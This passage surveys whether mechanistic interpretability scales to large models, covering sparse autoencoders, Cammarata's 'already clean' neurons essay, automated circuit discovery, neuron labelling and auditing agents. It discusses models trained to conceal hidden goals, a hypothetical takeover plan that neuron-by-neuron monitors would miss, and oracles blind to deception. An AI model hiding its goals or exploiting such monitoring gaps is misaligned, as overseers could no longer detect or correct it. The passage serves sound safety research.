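Another option is to train models whose circuits are easier to find. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues forced most of a model's weights to be zero during training, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then pruned the model to the smallest part that could still do a given task. One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. They could follow the whole circuit for this task, in which two neurons detect a quotation mark and its type, and an attention head copies the type to the end.

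On their set of simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those pruned from ordinary models that predicted text equally well. This is better evidence than a single neat example because it compares the two kinds of model on the same tasks. The researchers also checked that ablating the circuit in the full model destroyed the behaviour, which answers part of Casper's complaint about pruning.

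A weight-sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as an ordinary model of similar ability. Larger sparse models offered a better trade-off between ability and interpretability, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Chinchilla has over a thousand times as many weights. No developer is likely to use that much extra computing to make a leading model sparse, so the method will help with large models only indirectly. Researchers might find circuits in sparse models that recur in ordinary ones, or train a sparse model to imitate part of an ordinary one. Gao and colleagues have tried the second approach, with preliminary results.

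### Long outputs and agents

All these studies explain how a model chooses one token, or a few at most. People now use models to write long answers and to act as agents, which take many steps and respond to the results. An attribution graph covers one output token, so an answer of 500 tokens would need 500 graphs. Each graph would treat the earlier tokens as given, so someone would still have to work out how an early decision shaped the rest of the answer.

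Aghzal and colleagues' study of a web agent shows why circuit methods are hard to apply in this setting. To find out which components made the agent choose actions that weren't on the page's list, the researchers boosted MLPs and added noise to attention heads, one at a time. Some of these changes made the agent produce invalid actions, but the results were strings of nonsense, while the agent's natural errors were sensible plans for the wrong website. The experiments therefore didn't identify what caused the natural errors.

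Changing several components together did little better. The best combination corrected less than a tenth of the errors, and another corrected only 5.9 per cent while spoiling 27.6 per cent of the valid actions.

Patching also needs two prompts that differ in one controlled way, as when researchers replace the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum. Two steps by an agent usually differ in the page, the task and the agent's earlier actions. Aghzal and colleagues tried to make matched pairs by removing the agent's chosen action from the list of actions. The agent then invented an action only 38 per cent of the time, and after one step the two runs had diverged too far to compare. Corrupting the list also had no consistent effect. In half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same value before and could recover it from its history.

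The agent ran on a model a tenth of the size of Chinchilla, so the difficulty came from the length and variety of the task, and faster patching would not remove it. The study covers one agent and one kind of error, so other failures may be easier to trace. But Barez and colleagues still list scalability among the field's open problems, and warn that the gap between what models can do and what researchers can explain may widen as models grow.

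### What would settle the question

The existing studies can't show whether explanations get worse as models grow, because they used different models, tasks and ablations. A better test would apply one method to a family of models of increasing size. The researchers would choose the ablation in advance and draw the behaviours at random from ordinary use, including long answers and agents' actions. For each model, they would report the share of behaviours they could explain and how much work it took.

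A circuit would count as an explanation if it matched the model on most individual prompts as well as on average, stayed close to it when researchers removed groups of components from both, and correctly predicted what the model does on new prompts. If researchers could explain most behaviours this way at every model size, and the work grew much more slowly than the models, circuit analysis would have passed the test. Critics would have strong evidence that the method doesn't scale if the share of behaviours researchers could explain fell steadily with size despite ample computing power and labour, though a new method could still reopen the question.

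## Are neurons and features harder to read in larger models?

Tracing a circuit explains little if nobody can say what its parts respond to. These parts could be harder to read in a larger model, which has learned more, including many rare things, so researchers have more to identify. But a larger model also has more neurons, so each one could respond to a narrower range of things and be easier to describe.

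As models have grown, it has become harder to account for their activity with an SAE's dictionary of readable features. Some researchers ask instead whether people can read the neurons themselves, and in October 2026 one of the field's founders argued that they mostly can.

### From 512 neurons to GPT-4

Bricken and colleagues started with a layer of 512 neurons. Removing the layer made the model worse at predicting text, and substituting the reconstruction from their SAE with 4,096 features reversed 79 per cent of that decline.

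In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model. They trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in the activations. Roughly 65 per cent of the features in the largest SAE never fired on a large sample of text, leaving about 12 million that did.

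In the same year, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*). When they replaced the original activations with the SAE's reconstruction, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power.

These three results don't form a trend, because each team reported a different measure. An SAE that misses a third of the variation could do less harm than one that misses a twentieth, if the part it misses has less effect on the output. Gao and colleagues also made a fairer comparison by using one method on models of several sizes. Larger models needed more features to reach the same error, and each increase in dictionary size brought a smaller improvement. Small changes in that rate greatly affect how many features are needed. If the error were proportional to the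 dictionary's size raised to the power −0.2, halving the error would take 32 times as many features. At a power of −0.1, it would take 1,024 times as many.

Rare concepts are one reason that finding a model's features takes so much computing. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of them in their largest dictionary. They found that a dictionary tends to include a concept only once the dictionary's number of working features is roughly the inverse of the concept's frequency, so a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion working features. Anthropic said that finding a full set of features would take far more computing than training the model took.

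Later releases covered more models without attempting such a complete dictionary. Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind released in December 2025, covers models of up to 27 billion weights with dictionaries of up to about a million features. In the same year, Goodfire trained SAEs on DeepSeek's R1, a model with 671 billion weights.

The features that SAEs find are still readable. In an automated test, a random sample of Sonnet's SAE features was easier to interpret than a random sample of its neurons. The difficulty is with what the SAEs leave out. In *The Next Five Hurdles*, Olah wrote in July 2024 that researchers had made very significant progress on superposition. A year earlier, he would have called superposition the most important problem, and the next would have been how to get from millions of understandable pieces to an understanding of the whole model.

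### The error that larger dictionaries leave

Olah has also suggested that much of a neural network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter", as quoted in Hyperdimensional. Engels, Riggs and Tegmark borrowed the term "dark matter" for *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which examined what SAEs fail to reconstruct, mainly in Google's Gemma 2 models.

The obvious explanation for the error is that the dictionary is too small. If it has no feature for Lambeth, the reconstruction will lack whatever the model adds for Lambeth. Engels and colleagues reasoned that errors of this kind should be easy to predict with a weighted sum of the original activations, because a missing feature is itself a direction in those activations. When they tested this, they could predict about half of the error, and over 90 per cent of the variation in its size from token to token.

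The other half of the error, the nonlinear part, stayed roughly constant when the researchers compared dictionaries of increasing size at the same sparsity, while the linear part shrank. SAEs trained on the nonlinear part also did worse than those trained on the linear part, and it seemed to contain fewer missing features. It still affected the model, accounting for its share of the damage when the researchers inserted the reconstruction. Large and small SAEs also mostly reconstructed the same passages poorly.

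An SAE can make errors even when its dictionary is complete. With the Korean web request in the first section, the encoder returned overlapping features at half their strength, and adding a fourth feature wouldn't have helped. Real SAEs may fail for this reason, or because some of what the model represents isn't a set of straight directions. Engels and colleagues couldn't tell exactly what the nonlinear error consists of, but they reduced it very slightly with a better way of choosing the active features, and rather more by using the output of SAEs from earlier layers.

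This is a more serious problem for large models than the expense of big dictionaries. A developer with enough money can train a larger dictionary, but that won't remove any error that doesn't depend on dictionary size. The result applies only to standard SAEs, though, and isn't evidence against reading the network's own neurons.

### People reading units in vision models

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used human participants to test whether larger networks have more readable units. They showed each participant a set of images that strongly excited a unit and another set that did the opposite. The participant then saw two new images and chose which one excited the unit more. Someone who learned nothing from the examples would be right half the time.

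The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine models, from InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) to modern networks trained on hundreds of millions of images. Neither larger models nor larger datasets made units easier to read. None of the newer models had units that were easier to read than those in InceptionV1, which was almost a decade old, and units in the latest designs seemed somewhat harder to read.

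The experiment is good evidence because participants had to make predictions that could be wrong. But the nine models differed in design as well as size. The main test also used images with extreme activations, and participants did much worse when the researchers chose new images with less extreme ones. The task also doesn't directly test whether a neuron has one meaning, because a participant who has seen cats and cars among the examples can pick out a new photograph of a car without any idea why the two belong together.

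### Neural networks as "already clean"

Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and led the work on curve detectors, published the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* on 15 October 2026. He argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the confusing neurons in InceptionV1, and that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights. He calls this a working hypothesis.

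Cammarata contrasts superposition with a process he calls recursive generalization. In superposition, the same neuron represents unrelated things, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated in very small networks. In recursive generalization, a neuron acquires new meanings from the ones it already has. One neuron in Cammarata's essay began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the finished neuron would think it detected two unrelated things.

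If a network combines meanings in a neuron arbitrarily, researchers learn almost nothing from the combination and need something like an SAE to separate the meanings. But if each meaning developed from another, researchers can study the neuron directly and learn from which meanings it combines.

Cammarata's main evidence came from returning to InceptionV1, where researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer. He retrained the model with later improvements in architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones learned coarser concepts instead of the mixtures of unrelated things that superposition would predict. For example, one neuron in a small network might cover many kinds of car, while a larger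 network divided them among several neurons.

This part of the essay is the most relevant to scale because it varies size while keeping the kind of model the same. Its findings conflict with those of Zimmermann and colleagues, who found later architectures no more readable than InceptionV1. They sampled units throughout each network, while Cammarata's most striking figure is for a last layer, and the two used different tests. Cammarata also relied on his own and his tools' judgments of what was interpretable, whereas the participants in the earlier experiment had no stake in the answer.

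Cammarata also retracts his interpretation of the circuit that first suggested superposition. In *Zoom In*, a car feature seemed to spread across a set of dog neurons, and Cammarata and Olah thought the network stored it there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that to his knowledge nobody has published another circuit in which later neurons recover a feature stored this way.

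Even if these neurons had no superposition, the meanings of a shared neuron could still be unrelated. Bricken and colleagues' four-feature example showed that training can give a neuron two meanings without superposition, and the two need have nothing in common.

Clean neurons would not remove superposition from the rest of the network either. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a forum post that predates the essay, warns against treating the two ideas as one. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, one of the models Cammarata examined, has about 1.6 million neurons, which all add to a residual stream of 5,120 numbers per token. The residual stream can hold at most 5,120 completely separate directions, so the neurons' contributions must overlap there even if each neuron is clean.

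### The cat-and-car neuron again

InceptionV1's cat-and-car neuron, 4e:55, was the standard example of polysemanticity. Cammarata looked again at images he had seen hundreds of times and asked what one thing they might all show. His answer was a V shape, which can appear in both a pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle.

Other images support him. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a pool table's corner and the front of a bullet train also excite the neuron, while round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it doesn't fire for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These images are better evidence than the original cats and cars, because someone who thought the neuron detected cats and cars would not have predicted the pool table. Cammarata says InceptionV1 has more than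 a hundred similar neurons that each detect a pose or shape shared by different objects.

Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common. This is a more modest claim than calling it a shape detector that responds to any V, because a neuron that responds to certain objects containing a V might still depend on fur or headlights. The V shape also doesn't obviously account for cat legs, which Olah and colleagues listed as the third thing the neuron responds to. Following his own work on curve detectors, Cammarata could test the neuron on Vs drawn without any object, gradually round off their points, and read the weights to see whether the neuron takes its input from detectors of angled lines.

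Language models provide similar cases. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes Cammarata on a neuron that responded mostly to "pr" but also to some encoded web addresses and some Bengali. The mixture looked arbitrary until Cammarata decoded the addresses and found "pr" words in them.

However, searching for the common element is risky, because a clever person can find something in common between almost any set of things. Hyperdimensional, a newsletter sympathetic to the essay, illustrates this unintentionally. It describes a hypothetical neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin, all of which Italy produces. "Made in Italy" would be a convincing explanation only if the neuron also fired for Italian goods that weren't on the list and ignored shotguns from elsewhere.

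### The audits of language models

In 2023 Cammarata worked on an OpenAI project that used one language model to write explanations of the neurons in another, GPT-2 XL. By its most generous measure, the project could interpret about 1.7 per cent of the neurons, or some 5,200 out of 307,200. He has now re-examined GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools. Hindustan Times reports that he estimates about 70 per cent of the neurons in a random sample of 500 have just one main meaning.

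Cammarata's audit of Qwen3-32B gives higher figures, and counts "poles" instead of neurons. A neuron's value in this model can be positive or negative, and each sign counts as a separate pole. He estimates that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. He found similar results in models as large as Kimi K3.

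| Model | Year of audit | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 2023 | neurons with an adequate automatic explanation | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2026 | neurons with one main meaning, in a sample of 500 | about 70% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2026 | poles with one main job | roughly 90% |

The last two rows fit Cammarata's expectation that larger models are cleaner because their neurons have more room to specialise, but the difference may not come from size. Qwen3-32B is also several years newer than GPT-2 XL, with a different design and training data. Counting poles also makes a network look cleaner than counting whole neurons would. A neuron that responds to Korean at one end and to boats at the other has two clean poles but two unrelated meanings. If 90 per cent of poles have one job and the two ends of a neuron are independent, both ends are clean in only 81 per cent of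 neurons.

The result also depends heavily on how weak an activation the auditor includes. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds most strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages and the steam technology of the period. An auditor who looked only at the strongest activations would conclude that it represents just the Titanic. Cammarata says his estimates change with this cutoff and with what he counts as a single thing. He regards a single score as a rough guide, and included one because early reviewers felt lost without it.

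He also responds to readers who see unrelated jobs in his examples. His tool first reported such jobs for the Titanic neuron, but in many of those cases the neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool missed this because it used only the text before each activation. Bad tools can therefore make a neuron look messier than it is. They can also make it look cleaner, if they rely on a language model that tends to find a theme when asked for one.

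With a sample of 500, chance could move the 70 per cent figure by only about four points either way. It is uncertain whether another auditor would have reached the same verdicts. Cammarata has promised details in a companion paper, which had not yet appeared when IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* covered the dispute in October.

### The objections

Some people at OpenAI treated the essay as a historic event, but interpretability researchers were less enthusiastic. IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda called it interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and said that its definition of a neuron with one meaning is too loose. Several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

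More examples of the same kind would not easily answer Nanda's complaint about the definition. Cammarata can call "do it yourself" and "iy" a single job with an offshoot because they belong to one neuron with one history. But someone predicting when the neuron will fire needs to know about both, and the first wouldn't suggest the second. Cammarata thinks why meanings share a neuron matters more than how many there are. This is reasonable if the aim is to understand how networks learn, but a developer who wants to monitor a model also needs a complete list of the neuron's meanings.

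thezvi, which judges the essay to be good work that some people have oversold, objects to the comparison with 2023. The field didn't go from interpreting 1.7 per cent of neurons to 90 per cent by the same standard. In 2023 an automatic explanation had to predict a neuron's activations well enough to pass a numerical threshold, whereas the new audits ask whether a neuron has one main job. A neuron could pass the second test and fail the first if its job is clear but the explanation says little about how strongly it fires. Some of the increase must come from better tools, and the published figures don't separate that from the easier standard.

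*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report drawing on an interview in MIT Technology Review, includes two harsher verdicts. Potts, who is more optimistic than most about interpretability, said the essay was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of a leading model's inner workings.

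Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent can both be roughly right, because they measure different things. A researcher who can label most of a network's neurons may still be unable to explain its behaviour. Nanda likewise argues that researchers have to go beyond single neurons and explain how they connect into circuits. Cammarata partly agrees, since he has come to think of a neuron as a gate that controls what passes through a region of the network, which a label alone wouldn't describe.

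Nanda also doubts that anyone could guarantee a complete picture. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that, when it fires together with a neuron for socks, forms part of a plan to take over the world. Both labels could be correct, and a monitor that checked neurons one by one would still miss the plan. Qwen3-32B also has about 3.3 million poles, so even 2 to 4 per cent left unexplained means that nobody understands between 65,000 and 130,000 of them, and these could be important.

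Cammarata replies that understanding builds on itself. Every neuron that researchers explain limits what its neighbours could be doing, as in a crossword, so he thinks understanding a whole network may be easier than picking out a vague concept such as deception. He also suggests that this may be most of what the field needs, but calls that idea highly speculative. His argument would be strong if the early labels were reliable, but a wrong label that seems to fit can mislead researchers about the neighbouring neurons.

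### Goodfire's interest in the result

Cammarata works for Goodfire, which sells interpretability technology and benefits if people believe that networks can be understood. Investors valued the company at $1.25 billion in February 2026. OpenAI later considered buying it for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's November report, *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, in the outlet's newsletter, added that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during the talks. Goodfire has since agreed to place researchers inside OpenAI to analyse models during training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

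None of this makes the essay wrong, and Cammarata is arguing against papers that established his own reputation. But the audits depend on judgements about what counts as one thing, and someone with a stake in the result could get those wrong without noticing, so people outside Goodfire should repeat the audits.

### A blind test

The simplest way to check a loose definition is to include some neurons that certainly have two jobs. Researchers could make these by mixing the inputs that excite two unrelated neurons and presenting them as one neuron's. Judges would see real and spliced neurons in random order, without knowing which were which, and decide how many jobs each had. If they found one main job in 90 per cent of the real neurons but only 15 per cent of the spliced ones, Cammarata's standard would be useful for telling the two kinds apart. If they found a common theme in 70 per cent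 of the spliced ones, the standard would be too loose to be of much use.

To test whether neurons are harder to read in larger models, researchers should use a family of models that differ only in size and draw the same number of neurons at random from each layer. They would agree beforehand on the threshold below which judges can ignore an activation, and count a neuron's two poles as one neuron. For each neuron, one person or AI system would write an explanation from half of the examples. Another would use only that explanation to predict how strongly the neuron responds to the rest, including weak responses and inputs from unfamiliar datasets. The researchers would repeat the procedure with SAE features from the same models.

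If predictions from real neurons stayed accurate or improved as the models grew, and were about as good as those from SAE features, Cammarata would be right that researchers can read large networks without untangling them first. If accuracy fell with size, or stayed high only for the strongest activations, the labels would still help researchers find their way around a large model, but wouldn't let them rule anything out.

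## How much human labour interpretation needs and what machines can take over

Cammarata relied on AI tools for his audits, since nobody could read millions of neurons by hand. But naming neurons is only part of the work. To explain a behaviour, someone has to choose it, find the components behind it, propose what they do, test the proposal and judge the result. Wang and colleagues made all these decisions themselves when they studied the indirect object circuit. By 2026 machines could do a good deal of each step:

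| Step | What people still do | What machines can do |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a behaviour | pick the prompts and the measure of success | look for suspicious behaviour in many conversations |
| Find the components | set the level of detail and the cutoff | run the patching experiments and prune the network |
| Propose what they do | supply the components and the tools | write a hypothesis for each component |
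| Test the proposal | decide what counts as a fair test | design and run experiments |
| Judge the result | set the standard and check some verdicts | grade explanations in bulk |

Casper wanted people to screen interpretations rather than generate them, while one of his readers asked only that human labour grow much more slowly than the size of the network.

Even when machines do the screening, the human work can grow as fast as the network. Suppose a machine labels all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL and a person spends a minute checking each label. That takes 5,120 hours, or about two and a half working years, and a network ten times the size would take ten times as long. Checking a random sample of 500 labels takes about eight hours whatever the size of the network. But a sample only shows roughly what share of the labels are wrong, and a developer looking for one dangerous neuron needs to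 know which ones are.

### Finding the components

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues noticed that several teams had found circuits in much the same way. Each team picked a behaviour and a way to measure it, decided how finely to divide the network, and then patched activations until it had removed everything unnecessary. The paper's ACDC algorithm (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) automates the patching.

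ACDC treats the network as a graph, in which components such as attention heads are nodes and the connections between them are edges. The researcher supplies prompts that produce the behaviour, corrupted prompts that don't, and a threshold. The algorithm then works backwards from the output:

1. It takes one connection into the current node and replaces the activation passing along it with the one from a corrupted prompt.
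2. It measures how far the pruned network's predictions now are from the full model's, using the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities.
3. If the distance has grown by less than the threshold, it deletes the connection permanently. Otherwise it restores the connection.
4. When it has tried every connection into the node, it moves on to the next node.

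For example, suppose the distance is 0.20 and the threshold is 0.01. ACDC deletes a connection if cutting it raises the distance to 0.204, but keeps it if the distance rises to 0.25.

One test of ACDC used sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand. It also recovered all five types of component in the researchers' circuit.

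That saves an impressive amount of labour, but the researchers already knew the answer. Conmy and colleagues say that ACDC is not robust and fails with some settings. On two tiny transformers built to run known programs, it did poorly when it patched in activations from corrupted prompts, but recovered the circuits perfectly when it patched in zeros. Someone studying an unknown circuit would have no known answer to check the results against, so they couldn't tell which setting to trust.

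In one case, the order in which ACDC tried the connections also affected the result. This could happen if two heads do the same job, because the algorithm may delete whichever it tests first while the other makes up for the loss. ACDC applies its threshold to each deletion separately, so many small losses can add up.

ACDC doesn't explain what the surviving components do. Conmy and colleagues left that to people, though they thought automating it was an exciting research direction.

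### Naming neurons with a language model

A month later, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to label every neuron in GPT-2 XL. This was the OpenAI project that Cammarata later compared with his own audits. It repeated three steps for each neuron:

1. **Explain:** GPT-4 saw the pieces of text that excited the neuron most, with the activation at each token, and wrote a short explanation. According to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023), it saw the top five of 60,000 random excerpts, each 64 tokens long.
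2. **Simulate:** GPT-4 then used only the explanation to predict the neuron's activation at each token of a test text.
3. **Score:** The researchers calculated the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

Suppose GPT-4 labels a neuron "days of the week", and the neuron's activations on the words "see you Friday noon" are 0, 0, 8 and 4. Going by the label, the simulator predicts 0, 0, 10 and 0. Subtracting the averages gives (−3, −3, 5, 1) for the real activations and (−2.5, −2.5, 7.5, −2.5) for the predictions. The score is the sum of the products, divided by the square root of the two sums of squares multiplied together:

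```
score = (7.5 + 7.5 + 37.5 − 2.5) / √(44 × 75) = 50 / 57.4 = 0.87
```

The label gets a high score even though it misses "noon" completely. Correlation is also unaffected by scale, so predictions of 0, 0, 1 and 0 would have scored just as well.

A better test puts the simulated activations into the model and measures how much its output changes. Bills and colleagues tried this but mostly used correlation because the test took too much computing, according to *Automated Interpretability*, a set of university course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024).

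OpenAI reported in its summary of the paper that the vast majority of GPT-4's explanations scored poorly. Over 1,000 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8, but most of those neurons were not very interesting. Scores improved when GPT-4 thought of possible counterexamples and revised its explanation after seeing the neuron's activations on them, but people still wrote better explanations.

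The choice of what to label greatly affected the scores. Neurons in one layer averaged 0.147, but when the researchers searched the same layer for directions that were easy to explain, those directions averaged 0.718.

Atkinson and Feucht say that scores improve slowly as the model writing the explanations grows, and "plummet" as the model being explained grows. OpenAI suggested that the later layers of larger models may be harder to explain. If the trend holds, developers would need a much better model to write the explanations for each new generation of models. Cammarata's recent audits suggest that neurons don't get messier as models grow, in which case scores fell because of GPT-4's limits or because the explanations had to be short.

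### Testing the labels

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger, Potts and colleagues (2023) checked whether the highest-scoring neuron labels were true. They took 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose labels scored at least 0.8. For each label, a language model listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put them into sentences. The researchers also searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron and checked whether those passages fitted the label.

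The neurons fired on 64 per cent of the phrases that should have activated them according to their labels, and the labels covered only 50 per cent of the text that did activate them. Higher scores from GPT-4 didn't go with better results (a correlation of −0.1), but the researchers compared only high-scoring neurons, and such a narrow range would hide much of any relationship.

Huang and colleagues explain how a bad label can get a high score. Bills and colleagues scored each label on ten excerpts, the five that activated the neuron most and five chosen at random. A neuron that fires only for "2000" might be labelled "years 2000 and 2001". Half of that label is wrong, but only an excerpt containing "2001" would show this. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", there is about a 0.5 per cent chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does.

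The team then tested whether the neurons affected the model's behaviour. For example, they could run a prompt about the capital of Canada, give a group of neurons the activations they had for another country, and see whether the model named that country's capital. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their GPT-4 labels had no more effect than neurons chosen at random. Neurons whose activations closely tracked the relevant words had far more effect, so the labels had missed neurons that mattered.

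The first test counted any activation above zero as firing, so a label that correctly described only the strong activations would do badly. The second test doesn't have this problem, and it matters more to anyone who wants to use labels to edit a model. Vague wording was another difficulty. More than 30 per cent of the labels contained the phrase "related to", and a label such as "pizza and related food items" doesn't make clear whether pasta counts.

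Later work has automated labelling on a larger scale. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes an open system that labels the features of SAEs and introduces five new ways to score the labels. Such systems make it practical to label very large dictionaries without people writing the labels, but the number of labels a person can check still limits the work.

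### Agents that run their own experiments

GPT-4 had to explain each neuron from the examples researchers gave it, but an agent can gather more evidence. Atkinson and Feucht describe MAIA, which studies image models by generating pictures, editing them and observing how a neuron responds. On artificial neurons with known meanings, human judges slightly preferred MAIA's descriptions to ones written by people. MAIA also picked out neurons that recognised dog breeds regardless of background. A simple classifier that used only these neurons did better on test images than one that used all the neurons, which is the kind of practical benefit Casper asks for.

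Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, gave an agent the step that ACDC leaves to people. They tested it on six circuits that researchers had already explained, including two for the indirect object task. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.1, received the list of components and some prompts. For each component, it proposed three to five hypotheses, chose experiments, read the results and repeated this until it settled on an answer. It averaged 4.5 rounds and 14 tool calls per component. Claude then grouped components with similar functions, and GPT-5 matched the explanations to the published ones.

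The agent came fairly close to the experts but didn't consistently match them. It also did no better overall than a single request to Claude with a fixed set of experimental results. Haklay and colleagues looked more closely and found that agreement with published work is a poor test:

- Some published labels are doubtful. One head in Pythia-160M had the label "previous-token head", but on 150 pieces of ordinary text it attended most to the previous token only 42 per cent of the time.
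- Claude had memorised the indirect object circuit. When the researchers asked, it listed the heads by number and described their jobs without running any experiment.
- Claude could guess a plausible explanation for some of the other circuits from the task alone.
- The comparison ignores how the agent reached its answer, so a careful experiment gets no more credit than a lucky guess.

Memorisation was easy to miss because the Claude agent never mentioned that it recognised the task and mostly avoided the original terms. To test whether it used the experimental results, the researchers mixed increasing amounts of noise into them. Accuracy fell substantially once noise made up more than 70 per cent of the mixture, so memory can't fully explain the agent's accuracy. With less noise, accuracy hardly changed, perhaps because the agent was remembering the answer or because it could still make out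 the pattern.

They also propose a test that needs no expert labels. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should make little difference to the model's output. The published groupings did best on this test, random ones did worst, and the agent's fell in between on average. The test only checks whether heads belong together, so a well-chosen group would pass even if the agent had described its job incorrectly.

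### Auditing agents

An audit asks a broader question than a circuit study, namely whether anything is wrong with a model. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described three agents for this work in 2025, and tested them on models into which researchers had deliberately trained a flaw:

| Agent | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator | find the hidden goal of a model trained to conceal it | 13% of attempts, or 42% when another agent combined many investigations |
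| Evaluation builder | write a test for a behaviour that a researcher specifies | 88% of runs separated models with and without the behaviour |
| Red-teaming agent | find unspecified bad behaviour through hundreds of conversations | 7 of 10 implanted behaviours |

The investigator often fixed on an early hypothesis, which is why combining investigations helped. If ten independent investigations each had a 13 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one was right would be 75 per cent, but someone would still have to identify the right one among ten confident reports.

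The red-teaming result also depends on people, because a human had to review the many potentially worrying transcripts the agent produced. This arrangement is close to what Casper wanted, but it saves labour only if reviewing the transcripts is much quicker than finding the behaviour by hand, and the score of 7 out of 10 doesn't measure that.

Anthropic also cautions that its researchers developed the investigator on the same hidden-goal model they used to test it, and that implanted flaws may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. It has since released AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours, to compare agents more widely.

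Agents have one clear advantage over people as test subjects. A human auditor who has learned the answer can't play the game again, but researchers can start the same agent from scratch hundreds of times and measure whether a tool improves its chances of finding the answer.

### Turning activations into words

Someone still has to work out what SAE features and circuit diagrams mean. An activation oracle is a language model, typically a fine-tuned copy of the model under study, trained to answer questions about that model's activations, such as what language a text is in. Researchers insert the activations into the oracle's prompt in place of words, then ask the question. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) report in *Activation Oracles* that oracles matched or beat the best existing methods on auditing benchmarks.

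An activation oracle's answers are easy to read but can be hard to check. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a study in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. As a remedy, it describes sampling several answers and keeping only those that agree often enough. This should remove random errors, but not a mistake the oracle makes every time.

Oracles can also miss things. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes whether a concept is present in the activations from whether the oracle can put it into words, and describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. So when an oracle reports no deception, that is weak evidence that there is none.

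To train an oracle, researchers need questions whose answers they already know. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoided this by training two language models together. One turns an activation into a written explanation, and the other tries to recover the activation from the explanation alone:

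```
explanation    = verbalizer(activation)
reconstruction = reconstructor(explanation)
loss           = |activation − reconstruction|²
```

This resembles an SAE, but with a paragraph of text instead of a list of features. The researchers first trained both models on summaries Claude had written, because otherwise the verbalizer produced nonsense. The finished autoencoders accounted for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations.

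One of these autoencoders helped solve a real problem in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The autoencoder's explanations suggested that the model had inferred that the user's first language was Russian. This led researchers to inspect the training data, where they confirmed the hypothesis by finding examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses.

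The loss does not require an explanation to be true. One explanation, for a text about Korean historical records, wrongly included a mention of a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, among the text's contents. Invented details usually fitted the general subject, so they could easily mislead a reader who had not seen the text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for ways to spot false claims. Deleting a true claim generally worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to tell whether a particular claim was true. Claims that appeared at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They could establish both patterns only for claims about the input text, which anyone can check by reading it. They had no text against which to check claims about what the model believes or intends.

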